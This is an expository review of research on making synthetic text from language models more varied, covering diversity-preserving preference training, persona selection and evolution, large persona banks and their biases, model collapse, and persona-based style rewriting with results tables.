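Pan and colleagues changed the aim of training instead. Their method looks for the most varied set of probabilities whose average reward is at least as high as standard preference training would achieve. The solution leaves out the starting probabilities:

p(y) = exp(λ r(y)) / Z

The number λ is large enough to reach the required average reward. Answers with equal rewards now have equal probabilities, however common they were before.

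Suppose a model calls time a river with probability 0.6 and a thief with probability 0.1, and writes a garbled metaphor with probability 0.3. The river and thief metaphors each get a reward of 1, and the garbled metaphor gets 0. The table compares the two solutions, with β = 0.5 for standard training.

| | River | Thief | Garbled | Average reward | Effective ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.45 |
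| Standard optimum | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.82 |
| Maximum diversity at the same reward | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.38 |

Both methods reduce the garbled answers equally, but standard training keeps the old six-to-one preference for the river over the thief. That preference adds nothing to quality in this example, so the model could give more varied answers without losing any reward.

The starting probabilities keep the model close to text it already writes well. Without them, nonsense that happens to get a high reward is as likely as a good answer with the same reward. Pan and colleagues therefore also derived a compromise that weakens the influence of the starting probabilities without removing it.

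They tested both versions on four small models of one to eight billion parameters. Each version produced more diverse answers than standard preference training in every setting, and they report no loss of quality, as judged by GPT-4o. The models had already been through instruction training, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer used the method from the start.

All three approaches need access to a model's weights, and two also need the base model. Someone using a closed model through a chat interface can change only the prompt and perhaps a few sampling settings.

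### Choosing personas that lie far apart

Moon and colleagues looked for sets of personas that would make a single model's answers more varied. They started with 997 persona descriptions and converted each into an embedding. To compare two personas, they used a measure called Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v))

Here u and v are the first 128 numbers of the two embeddings, and Σ describes how those numbers vary across the pool. The formula gives more weight to differences that are unusual in the pool. For example, suppose the personas' embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A difference of 1 then counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 2 in the second.

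Their selection method finds the five personas whose closest pair is as far apart as possible. This keeps out near-duplicates, which maximising the average distance could let in if the other three personas were far away. The software links the two most distant personas, then the next most distant pair, and continues until five personas are all linked to one another. The last link is the shortest in that set, and no other set of five has a longer shortest link.

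Selection can only use personas that are already in the pool, so the researchers also evolved new ones. In each round, the software draws random groups of five personas. From each group, it picks the persona farthest from its nearest neighbour and the one in the emptiest region of the embedding space. A language model then rewrites these personas, guided by written feedback on how isolated they are. A rewritten persona joins the pool if it is clearly more isolated than the original by both measures, or if it is in the top quarter of the pool on both. The pool grew from 997 to 1,869 personas, and the selection method then chose five.

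The shortest distance was 13.67 for five random personas, 20.98 for five selected from the original pool and 24.42 for five from the evolved pool. The process did not depend on how a model would answer any particular question, so the same personas could be used for several tasks.

Moon and colleagues also chose five personas to best represent the pool, requiring most of the pool to be close to at least one of them. These personas produced slightly less varied answers than the random ones. Researchers who want to reflect a population therefore need a different set of personas from those who want many ideas.

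### New uses for a tin can

The main test was the Alternative Uses Task, a standard creativity test in which people think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Gemma 4 31B suggested uses for seven objects, including a book, a fork and a tin can. The researchers compared 25 uses per object from each method, five from each of five answers. With personas, each answer came from a different persona. The researchers say they added the persona to the prompt for the task, which could mean either the system prompt or the user's message.

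The diversity score measures how large a region the embeddings of the uses cover. Because embeddings can be misleading, the researchers also had people sort the uses into categories. An LLM judge, Qwen 3.6 27B, rated utility from 1 to 5 and checked that each use was valid.

| Prompt | Diversity | Categories per valid use | Mean cosine distance | Utility | Valid uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | 0.288 | 0.188 | 4.30 | 98.4% |
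| Random personas | 1.54 | 0.331 | 0.202 | 4.28 | 99.3% |
| Selected personas | 1.96 | 0.357 | 0.202 | 4.23 | 98.6% |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.431 | 0.214 | 4.08 | 98.5% |
| Personas written for the task | 3.46 | 0.561 | 0.216 | 3.59 | 93.0% |
| Creativity prompt | 5.15 | 0.503 | 0.179 | 3.38 | 96.8% |
| Creativity prompt and evolved personas | 6.11 | 0.580 | 0.197 | 3.38 | 97.9% |

Random personas raised diversity by only 8.7%, and the margins of error for the two scores overlap. These margins reflect repeated runs with the same five personas, so they don't show how much the result would change with a different random set. Evolved personas raised diversity by 78.8% and reduced utility by about 5%.

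The poet persona in Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphor experiment combined a role with a request for originality. Here, the request can be examined without the evolved personas, and it raised diversity far more than they did. The creativity prompt, which defines a creative use, raised the diversity score to 5.15 and lowered utility from 4.30 to 3.38. Adding evolved personas raised diversity further, to 6.11, and left utility at 3.38, so the large fall in utility came from the creativity prompt and not from the personas.

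Among the prompts that changed only the personas, each gain in variety came with a proportionally larger loss of utility. Random personas added 0.043 categories per use and lowered utility by only 0.02. Evolved personas added 0.143 and lowered utility by 0.22, while task-specific personas added 0.273 and lowered it by 0.71. The creativity prompt alone added fewer categories than the task-specific personas and lowered utility more.

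Some loss of utility is unavoidable in this test. When the researchers asked for common uses instead of alternative ones, the average utility was 4.86, because the most practical use of a fork is the usual one. A method that produces more unusual uses will therefore tend to score lower on utility, even if every use is a good answer. The metaphors about time don't have this problem, since a thief can be as good a metaphor as a river.

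The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Evolved personas increased the diversity score by 79%, but they increased the average cosine distance between uses by only 14%. The creativity prompt more than tripled the diversity score, yet the average cosine distance fell slightly. Cosine distance weights all directions in the embedding space equally, whereas the diversity score gives more weight to directions in which the uses rarely differ. The rise in the number of categories is better evidence that the model produced more kinds of ideas.

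A control with nonsense personas shows why the categories matter. Moon and colleagues replaced the content words of some personas with invented ones, then deleted any invented words that appeared in the answers. The valid uses then scored 3.14 for diversity, higher than with the evolved personas, but they covered fewer categories per use (0.384 against 0.431), and only 69% of all uses were valid.

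For the book, the fork and the tin can, the researchers also compared the model with people who had taken the test in an earlier study. Five people's uses covered 0.739 categories per use, against 0.411 for the evolved personas and 0.562 for the evolved personas with the creativity prompt. But the people's uses had the smallest average cosine distance, 0.149. By that measure, the people appear less varied than the model with no persona, even though their uses fell into more than twice as many categories. The people didn't work under the same limits on wording, which may account for some of the difference in embeddings.

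### How far the result can be trusted

Moon and colleagues expected that the farther apart the personas in a set were, the farther apart their answers would be. Across 14 sets, the correlation on the Alternative Uses Task was 0.40, but the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.19 to 0.78, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship or none. Better support comes from a more direct comparison of six pairs of sets, each pair built from the same pool with the same distance measure. In all six, the set chosen for distance produced more widely separated answers than the set chosen to represent the pool.

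All the answers came from one model, and one judge gave all the utility ratings. The researchers compared the judge's ratings with those of two people on 139 uses. For utility, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the people's average, while the two people's ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with each other. A 5% loss of utility is small given the judge's imprecision, and people might have rated the loss as larger or smaller.

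The researchers then used the same evolved personas for five of the open-ended queries from Jiang and colleagues' collection. The average cosine similarity between answers was 0.946 with no persona, 0.864 with random personas and 0.798 with evolved ones. Random personas had a clear effect here, unlike on the Alternative Uses Task. Nearly all the answers were valid, but validity is a low standard. The judge's quality ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the average ratings of about 25 people. Personas therefore made the answers to these queries more varied, but these results don't establish whether the answers were as good.

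## Why do synthetic datasets written by many personas still sound alike?

Moon and colleagues made one model's answers more varied with only five well-separated personas. Laboratories that produce training data have mostly relied on quantity instead, using banks of a million personas or more. Their datasets cover many topics, but the texts often share phrases, settings and a manner of writing.

### From a persona bank to a trained model

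The best-known persona bank is Persona Hub, from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Chan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, showed web pages to a language model and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. To reach people who leave few traces online, they then asked the model who was close to each persona. For example, a nurse at a children's hospital leads to a sick child, and a shelter worker leads to a beggar. After six rounds of this, they removed descriptions with a similarity above 0.9, measured first by shared words and then by embeddings, which left just over a billion personas.

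The next step is to add one persona to a request such as "create a math problem". Chan and colleagues put the persona in the same prompt as the request and did not test a separate system prompt. GPT-4 wrote 1.09 million problems this way, one per persona. GPT-4o solved them, and the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2 7B, on most of the problems and their solutions.

"Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas" claimed that Persona Hub can ensure diversity "even at a billion scale". As evidence, it compared how similar pairs of personas were with how similar the problems written for them were. More similar personas tended to produce more similar problems, but the problems were less alike than the personas. When two personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75.

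Comparing a few hundred pairs of texts can't show that a billion texts are varied. Suppose GPT-4 could write only 10,000 kinds of problem, all equally common. Two problems chosen at random would differ in kind 99.99% of the time, so a small sample of pairs would look varied. But a million problems would contain about a hundred of each kind.

Tülu 3, an open family of models with published training data, used about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the personas were meant to stop the generating model from falling into repetitive patterns. GPT-4o wrote maths problems, programming tasks, and instructions with a condition that software can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Each prompt for the instructions contained a persona and one example. The developers wrote only 33 examples, so each was used for an average of about 900 of the 29,980 generated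 instructions.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas starts with statistics instead of web pages. *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, by Meyer and Corneil, describes a statistical model that draws each person's age, job, home and other attributes from sources such as census tables. The software adds scores for five personality traits. A language model then writes the person's background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, and a further request produces nine short descriptions, including one of how the person travels. The profile goes in the ordinary prompt, while the system prompt contains general rules, such as avoiding stereotypes. The collection has about 53 million personas from seven countries.

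Meyer and Corneil argue that 10,000 customer queries written without personas would be variations on a handful of imagined customers, whereas personas such as a retired electrician in Pittsburgh and a graduate student in Bengaluru would each lead to a meaningfully different prompt. They don't measure how different the prompts are.

### Persona-written instructions against human-written ones

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compares the diversity of instructions from Persona Hub and Tülu 3 with that of two human-written collections, Dolly and No Robots. It is an earlier version of the same researchers' paper on personas and word limits.

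| Instructions | Compression ratio | Grammatical repetition | N-gram diversity | Self-repetition | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (human) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (human) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Higher n-gram diversity means more variety, while higher values in the other columns mean less. Both persona-written sets were more repetitive than both human-written sets on all five measures. Compression shrinks the Tülu 3 instructions to 31% of their original size, compared with 40% for No Robots. The gaps between the persona-written and human-written sets are much smaller for meaning than for wording.

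The comparison doesn't show that personas caused the repetition, because it has no synthetic instructions written without personas. Some of the repetition also comes from the task. The Tülu 3 instructions cover only 25 types of checkable condition, so thousands of them inevitably specify a number of words or paragraphs, while No Robots covers a broad range of open-ended tasks. Differences in the length and number of texts could also explain part of the gap. Still, any variety the personas added was not enough to make the wording as varied as people's.

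### How the likeness gets in

The similarity can begin in the persona descriptions, because a model usually writes those too. Chen and Kumar (2026), in *Synonymix*, gave the open model gpt-oss-120b demographic facts from a large American survey and had it write 30 first-person life stories. The facts differed, but the stories were very similar in structure and style, and several included a fluorescent lamp and a kitchen floor.

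One of the stories is about a 26-year-old optometrist. At eight, he sits on the cracked kitchen floor while his mother irons. At fifteen, fluorescent lights buzz in his school's science lab, and at twenty-six, a fluorescent light flickers in the break room just before he loses his job. Almost every scene has a smell, from laundry detergent to burnt coffee, and most end with a lesson or a resolution. None of this was in the survey data, which did include four siblings who never appear in the story.

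Chen and Kumar tried to make the stories more varied with verbalized sampling, using the versions that the model rated as unlikely, but the same stylistic markers remained. Because the same model writes every version, a story with an unusual plot can still include familiar details, such as the lamp. Chen and Kumar don't say how many stories shared these details. Their prompt also followed a standard life-story interview about formative experiences, which could explain some of the shared structure but not the similar lighting.

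The persona can be too narrow even when its description is short. To train a chatbot for practising English, Li, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *EDEN*, had ChatGPT invent a general persona and a Chinese college student, then write a conversation between the two. In seven conversations about favourite foods, the student chose hot pot three times, dumplings three times and Peking duck once. In ten about favourite songs, the student chose "The Moon Represents My Heart", a ballad made famous in the 1970s, six times and other old Chinese songs the rest of the time.

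Li, Shao and colleagues responded by changing the student from Chinese to anyone whose first language wasn't English. This probably increased the variety in the whole dataset, but they report no new count. If ChatGPT gives every Brazilian student the same dish and every Korean student the same song, the change adds differences between personas without adding variety within each one.

Personas affect the output less when the task is detailed. When Chan and colleagues specified that the maths problems had to involve finance and probability, the problems became more alike. Kambhatla and colleagues found something similar in their experiment on responses, which assigned a persona at random to each prompt within a scored set. DeepSeek-V3's answers for a detailed persona and its short version tended to be more similar when the prompt was longer, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Training data often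 needs detailed prompts like these.

Filtering out near-duplicate personas doesn't remove a model's writing habits. Persona Hub's filter compares persona descriptions, so two clearly different people can pass it and still lead the model to write nearly the same text. Doan and colleagues generated 795,743 profiles for the persona bank in PersonaFactory. An LLM judge kept 95.5% of them, and a diversity filter then removed another 17,092, leaving 743,010. The diversity filter rejected near-duplicate descriptions and limited how many profiles could come from the same demographic group. Neither rule would catch a favourite phrase that appears in thousands of otherwise different profiles. Even a filter that compared whole life stories could miss a repeated detail like the kitchen floor, because it takes up only a few words in a page of text.

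The answers may have less variety than the questions. Chan and colleagues used a million personas to write maths problems, but GPT-4o solved them all with the system message "You are a helpful assistant." GPT-4o also wrote the solutions to Tülu 3's persona-based maths problems. A model trained on these pairs learns to write like the answers, so it can learn the same default voice from an electrician's question and a linguist's. Answering without a persona is sensible for mathematics, since a persona could introduce errors, but it makes the number of personas a poor measure of the variety of style in the training data.

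### Bias in persona banks

A large persona bank can also contain many personas with the same outlook. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million American personas with six open models. The simplest personas had only an age, sex, race and state, all drawn from census data. More detailed versions added facts chosen by the model, such as income, and then political views and leisure interests. The most detailed were free-form biographies. A model then answered questions as each persona, with the persona and the question in one prompt.

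When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote and played the personas, those based only on census data came closest to the actual result of the 2024 presidential election. The vote moved further left as the model supplied more of the persona, until the Democrats won every state. The more detailed personas also tended to prefer *La La Land* to *Transformers* and an expensive green car to a cheap polluting one. Since the census-only personas went through the same voting procedure, the added detail must account for much of the shift. The shift need not be to the left, since Yi-34B, which the researchers tested separately, leaned to the right.

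The biographies were also more positive than the simpler personas. Those for Florida prominently featured "love", "proud", "family" and "community", and lacked words for hardship. Chen and Kumar's optometrist does face hardship, but each setback in his story becomes a reason to work harder. A million personas like these give a data generator far fewer than a million points of view.

Basing personas on real statistics helps with some of this. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the million Korean personas in Nemotron-Personas with official data. The shares for age, sex and province matched closely, but several relationships between attributes were too weak. Bae measured their strength with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 when two attributes are unrelated to 1 when one fully determines the other. V between field of study and occupation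 was 0.236 in a survey of Korean graduates but only 0.080 among the personas.

In that survey, the share of graduates in plant and machine jobs was 14.84 percentage points higher for engineering than for humanities, but among the personas the gap was 1.00 point. The bank can therefore have the right number of engineering graduates while their jobs are much the same as everyone else's. This happens because sex, income, education and field of study each influence occupation independently in the Korean dataset, as NVIDIA's documentation acknowledges. That is hard to reconcile with Meyer and Corneil's description of attributes that vary together as they do in real populations.

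Bae also found two to three times the official share of women in male-dominated occupations. The overall link between sex and occupation passes or fails the test depending on how job titles are sorted into official categories. The choice of official figures also matters. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out that a released dataset stays fixed while the population changes, so the distance between them can change over time.

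Another approach is to base each persona on one real person's writing. *SYNTHIA* (Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues, 2025) used a model to turn people's posts on the social network Bluesky into life stories. An LLM judge found contradictions in 18% of these stories, compared with 63% of fully synthetic ones and 4% of persona descriptions written by people. In one contradictory story, the narrator is born into a wealthy family but wants to help his immigrant parents with living expenses.

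Different models wrote the two synthetic sets, so the real posts may not explain all of the difference between them. The personas' survey answers also improved only modestly. On one survey, the average distance from real answers was 0.38 for personas based on real posts and 0.43 for fully synthetic ones. On the other, both scored 0.35. The human benchmark was below 0.1 on both surveys. Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not test whether the stories based on real posts shared fewer stock phrases.

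### What the data does to a trained model

Repetitive data can still be useful. The Tülu 3 developers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on their full collection, then repeated the training without parts of it, including the persona data and WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots.

| Test | All data | Without persona data | Without WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 53.6 | 70.1 |
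| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 84.5 | 85.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 76.8 | 75.8 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 | 48.9 | 45.2 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Average of all 12 tests | 60.1 | 58.6 | 58.9 |

The persona data greatly improved the model's ability to follow checkable instructions, as expected, because its 25 types of condition came from the test itself. It had little effect on mathematics and programming. The school mathematics score was slightly higher without the persona data, although the paper's text describes a drop. On open-ended requests, where style matters most, the persona data made the model slightly worse and the real conversations made it much better.

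These results show that the data helped, but not that the personas did. Removing the persona data also removed most of the examples of checkable instructions, and the developers did not replace them with similar examples written without personas. The evidence for Persona Hub lacks the same comparison. After training on its maths problems, Qwen2 7B scored 64.9% on MATH, compared with 49.6% for the version that Qwen's own developers had tuned to follow instructions, but a million problems written without personas might have done as well.

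Nearly all of these tests also check whether individual answers are correct or acceptable, so a model that opened every reply with the same sentence could still do well on them. Li, Shao and colleagues trained their chatbot only on the conversations with the broader student persona, so they can't say whether the hot pot version would have produced a more repetitive chatbot.

### Repeated training and narrow style

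Much of the concern about synthetic data comes from a different situation, in which each new model trains on text written by the previous one. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues called the result "model collapse". Rare material disappears first, and later models produce a narrower and narrower range of text. In the same year, Guo and colleagues found that models' writing became less diverse with each round of this training, especially in creative tasks.

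A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose people write n texts, each expressing one idea. A model learns the exact share p of each idea and writes n new texts, which replace the old ones as training data for the next model. Let D be the probability that two texts drawn at random, with replacement, express different ideas:

D = 1 − Σ p²

By chance, some ideas appear slightly more often in the new texts than in the old ones, and others less often. An idea absent from one round never comes back. If an idea's share of the old texts is p and each round has n texts, the variance of its new share is p(1 − p)/n. These variances add up to D/n, where D = 1 − Σp². The average value of Σp² rises by that amount, so each round multiplies the expected value of D by 1 − 1/n. With 100 texts per round, D falls on average to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value after 100 rounds.

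If the new texts are added to the old ones instead of replacing them, they make up only 1/(t + 1) of the collection in round t. The chance variation in the shares is then 1/(t + 1) as large and its variance 1/(t + 1)² as large, so the round multiplies the expected value of D by 1 − 1/(n(t + 1)²). With 100 texts per round, D keeps more than 99% of its original value on average, however many rounds follow, so collapse in this model comes from discarding the earlier texts.

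Persona-written data can sound alike even without repeated rounds of training on generated text. If ChatGPT chooses hot pot for 43% of Chinese students, a model that learns accurately from those conversations will do the same after one round of training. Generating a million more conversations would only reproduce the 43% more precisely. Keeping all the earlier texts wouldn't help either, because their range was narrow from the start.

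Human text can correct the imbalance only in proportion to its share of the dataset. If 10% of real students chose hot pot, mixing equal numbers of real and synthetic conversations would lower hot pot's share to about 27%. Real students would also name dishes that ChatGPT never mentioned.

More recent work supports mixing synthetic data with real data and checking it, at least for a model's general performance. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes the software behind Nemotron-Personas, summarises several of these results. Kang and colleagues (2025) found that models needed less training to reach a given level of prediction error when their data combined rephrased web text with natural text, but not when it contained only rephrased text. Hugging Face (2026) found that the choice and variety of rephrasing prompts strongly affected the trained model's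 performance. Greco and colleagues also cite Feng and colleagues on the need to verify synthetic data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues on combining it with real data.

This evidence is more relevant to collapse than to narrow style. A filter that checks correctness will accept correct solutions even if they are all in the same voice, and prediction error doesn't measure how varied a model's own writing is. Mixing in human text should help with both problems, and WildChat's effect on open-ended requests is encouraging. But the Tülu 3 experiment measured the quality of the answers, not their diversity.

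## Which persona designs make synthetic text more varied in style?

Most personas in large persona collections describe who someone is but not how they write. Doan and colleagues checked 200,000 descriptions from Persona Hub and found that only 1.4% mentioned writing habits. A description like "a retired bus driver who keeps pigeons" gives a model subjects to write about, but the model can cover all of them in its default voice. Adding "types in lowercase, rarely uses a full stop, sends one short line at a time" changes how a message looks whatever its subject.

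A biography should therefore mainly change a text's content, while explicit fields for typing habits, sentence length and language mixing should mainly affect its style. But Won and Hu's one-sentence native-speaker persona changed the tone of advice even though it had no style fields. Nearly all the research on such fields concerns messages from simulated users, not an assistant's answers.

### How PersonaFactory rewrites a conversation

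PersonaFactory, the system that produced the Genk rewrite, stores each persona in two layers. The background layer covers age, home, job, education, languages, hobbies, attitude to AI and skill with technology. The style layer has separate fields for capital letters, punctuation, emoji, abbreviations, typing errors, message structure and greetings. It also covers sentence length and language mixing, and includes two to four personal quirks and a sample message.

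The software draws the job independently of the region, because in early versions too many Swiss personas were watchmakers or software engineers. The style layer, however, depends on the persona's background. A language model fills it in, with instructions to derive typing habits from the person's age, education, technical skill and native language, so the profile includes the model's assumptions about how such people type.

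The software then pairs a persona with an existing message. In the main mode, it chooses among personas who speak the message's language and favors those from a place the message mentions or with a profile similar in meaning to the message. With this matching, 72.5% of rewrites adopted the persona's style, compared with 50.4% when the persona was chosen at random from those who spoke the same language. In a second mode, the software picks any persona at random, has a model translate the message literally into that persona's language, and then restyles the translation.

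The rewriting model receives the profile and the original message in a single user message. Its instructions are to keep every requirement, add nothing from the persona's background and use at most two stylistic elements. The software hides quotations, code, links and numbers before the rewrite and restores them afterwards. If the rewrite is missing any of these or is less than half as long as the original, the software keeps the original. About 6% of messages stayed unchanged for these and similar reasons.

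Finally, a model writes a new reply. Its system prompt describes the user's background and writing habits, not a persona for the assistant. If the reply doesn't lead naturally to the user's next message in the original conversation, the model revises it up to twice. The software doesn't save the system prompt with the conversation, so a model trained on the data has to pick up the user's style from the visible messages, as it would in real use.

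### Four versions of the same persona

Doan and colleagues tested how much detail a persona needs by having Gemma 4 31B rewrite 800 messages with no persona and with three versions of each matched profile. The shortest version was one sentence in the style of Persona Hub. The second followed the format of SynthPAI, an earlier set of profiles for simulating Reddit users, and included a prose description of writing style. The third was the full PersonaFactory profile. An LLM judge scored the results.

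| Persona | Words | Style adopted | Request kept | Request kept, language changed | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.11 |
| Short biography | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| SynthPAI format | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% | 94.0% | 0.22 |
| Full profile | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% | 89.2% | 0.28 |

The short biography nearly doubled the edit distance (roughly the fraction of characters that differ from the original) but hardly moved the text towards the persona's style. This was almost inevitable, because the judge compared each rewrite with the full profile, and a rewriter that has seen only "a retired bus driver" can't know that this driver avoids capital letters. The 5.5% therefore shows only that a model can't guess a particular person's habits from a biography, and different biographies may still lead to different styles.

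The judge had also seen the full profile in the same words as the rewriter, which could have favoured rewrites that echoed it. Three judges who saw a plain list of style attributes instead still ranked the full profile first. However, real SynthPAI profiles with hand-written style descriptions produced results on par with PersonaFactory's, so a careful prose description can apparently work as well as a set of fields.

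Most of the lost requests came from messages that changed language. For messages in English, the full profile kept 99.3% of requests. These figures come from a lenient check, which passes 91.5% of the messages that a stricter check marks as changed. On 646 of the 800 messages, the stricter check found the same request in 94.6% of rewrites without a persona and in about 90% with the full profile. Rewriting without a persona therefore changed the request about half as often as rewriting with the full profile.

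### More information or better structure?

The full profile has more information than the SynthPAI version and also arranges it in separate fields. Doan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the added information and the arrangement in two experiments.

In the first test, the style layer was either a set of fields or a description of one or two short sentences. The judge preferred the fields in 60% of pairs and the description in 33%, and the two formats preserved the request equally often. The researchers treat this as a test of structure alone, but such a short description may leave out habits that the fields include.

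In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers turned the entire profile into continuous prose with the same facts and length. Judges no longer preferred the fields on style, choosing them in 50% to 51% of decided pairs. But rewrites based on the fields preserved the request more often, by 5 percentage points, and read more naturally. The stronger style therefore seems to come from the added information, while the structure mainly helps the rewriter preserve the request.

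The choice of rewriting model matters at least as much. In a test that varied one background attribute at a time, style adoption differed by only 2 percentage points between attributes but by 35 points between four rewriting models. Ministral 3 14B adopted the style in about 96% of cases but kept the original request in only 38%, compared with 77% for Gemma. Ministral also added content to 8.9% of messages when it had no persona, while Gemma did so in 1.5% when it had only the background layer. Invented demands like those in the Genk rewrite therefore come partly from the rewriting model.

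### Did the messages become more varied?

A high rate of style adoption doesn't guarantee diversity. If every profile specified lowercase, a perfect rewriter would make all the messages look alike. Doan and colleagues therefore also measured the average distance between messages using a style embedding, which is meant to capture how a text is written rather than its subject.

| Original messages | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
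|---|---|---|
| Nemotron (synthetic) | 0.274 | 0.744 |
| UltraChat (synthetic) | 0.567 | 0.801 |
| WildChat (real users) | 0.857 | 0.737 |

Rewriting made the synthetic messages much more varied and the real ones less varied. Real users already have thousands of different habits, and the rewriter replaces these with its own version of a smaller set. The comparison has no persona-free rewrites, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the personas. Some of the gain may also come from messages that changed language, if the comparison includes them.

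The rewrites sometimes exaggerated real users' style. The share of synthetic messages starting in lowercase rose from 0.5% to 43%, compared with 27% among real users. Greetings, slang and emoji appeared several times more often than in real messages, although only about 5% of profiles specified frequent emoji. An instruction to use no more than two such markers per message raised the share that a judge found natural from about 84% to 88%, but lowered style adoption from about 64% to 55%. The released dataset predates this limit.

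The personas' other habits hardly showed in the text. Personas who preferred long messages lengthened it by about half, but those who preferred short ones did not shorten it, perhaps because a rewrite has to keep every requirement. Differences between personas from countries that share a language also did not match those among real users, so a Mexican and a Spanish persona may differ more in their profiles than in their messages.

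A classifier using only typing style distinguished synthetic messages from real ones with 91.3% accuracy before rewriting and 76.2% afterwards. A stronger classifier, trained on real messages and rewrites of them, reached 84.6%. Its accuracy was only 75.9% on paraphrases written without a persona, so the personas made rewrites of real messages easier to detect.

AI experts were less certain, classifying 26 of 44 rewrites as human, compared with 29 of 41 real messages. This study had only 11 submissions across nine languages, and the one Greek rater gave 11 of 18 messages the lowest score for style. LLM judges are a poor check on realism because they classified 83% to 89% of the rewrites as human but were barely better than chance at telling rewrites from real messages.

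### What a model learns from the conversations

Doan and colleagues trained the base version of Apertus, an open eight-billion-parameter model, on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations.

| Training data | Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Original messages, new replies without a persona | 65.1 | 67.7 |
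| Restyled messages, original replies | 64.1 | 69.6 |
| Restyled messages, new replies for that user | 69.7 | 67.0 |

Restyling only the user's side made the model worse at following instructions. When the replies were also written for the restyled user, the model followed instructions slightly better than the one trained on the original data, but it was worse at mathematics. Two outside judges preferred its answers to those of the original-data model in 55% to 58% of comparisons, after adjustment for length. None of the versions measurably improved the model's handling of typing errors and other messy input, which is surprising because the data was full of informal typing.

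The trained model's own answers also became more varied in style. The researchers sent it 300 requests, each written in the styles of 12 different users. The average style distance between its 12 answers to each request was 0.325, compared with 0.227 for the model trained on the original conversations. The content of the answers was about equally stable for both models.

A separate experiment suggests that the unsaved system prompt contributed much of this variety. Its training sets all had the same restyled user messages and differed only in the replies. Replies written without a system prompt gave a distance of 0.187 for a trained Llama model and 0.185 for Apertus. Replies written with an unsaved system prompt that described the user gave distances of 0.293 and 0.380. This supports the concern that persona-written questions with default answers add little variety to an assistant's style.

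### Style without a biography

A style field can also work without a description of a person. Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, created training data for software that sorts customers' messages by purpose, such as changing a booking. They had no examples labelled by people, so they used GPT-4.1 mini to write whole dialogues from definitions of each purpose.

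Some prompts included a writing style, such as polite, grammatical questions, a few keywords, blunt commands, or slang with occasional emoji. Others included topic details, such as a destination and the number of travellers. For each version of the prompt, the researchers trained two small classifiers on 1,000 synthetic dialogues and tested them on messages from a real trip-planning service and from a public dataset. The table gives their accuracy.

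| Details in the prompt | Trip planning, Llama | Trip planning, DistilRoBERTa | Public data, Llama | Public data, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 63.4% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Topic only | 71.5% | 59.5% | 76.6% | 76.4% |
| Style only | 75.1% | 66.2% | 78.1% | 81.3% |
| Both | 72.2% | 67.1% | 77.4% | 78.5% |

Style alone gave the best result in three of the four columns, and topic details sometimes made the classifier worse. The table has no margins of error, and over half of the real trip-planning messages belong to a single category, so small differences mean little.

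Another of their experiments shows why style matters in a classifier's training data. When all categories had synthetic training data, the average F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for two chosen categories was 0.84. It fell to 0.38 when the researchers gave all the other categories human-written data instead. The classifier had probably learned to recognise those two categories by the model's uniform style, which didn't help it classify messages from real people.

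Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also tried writing the dialogues in the default voice and restyling them afterwards. This was usually less effective than specifying the style from the start, and one restyling model changed the message's purpose in 7.4% of cases. PersonaFactory restyles because it starts from conversations worth preserving, and there is less reason to add this second step without such conversations.

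*Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (Kim and Jurgens, 2026) uses a much larger collection of styles. It has 1,010 style features, such as "Use kindergarten-level language" and "Use antithesis for effect", in 26 categories. Three models each answered 300,000 real questions from sites such as Reddit twice, with one to ten features in the prompt. The dataset contains the resulting 1.8 million answers and 300,000 human answers for comparison.

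On a plot of the style embeddings, the models' default answers are close to those they give when told to "Use professional language only", while the human answers are close to those the models give when told to "Use short, punchy words". The plot has only two dimensions, but it suggests that any persona meant to write like people online should include a field for short, plain wording. The questions and answers are all in English.

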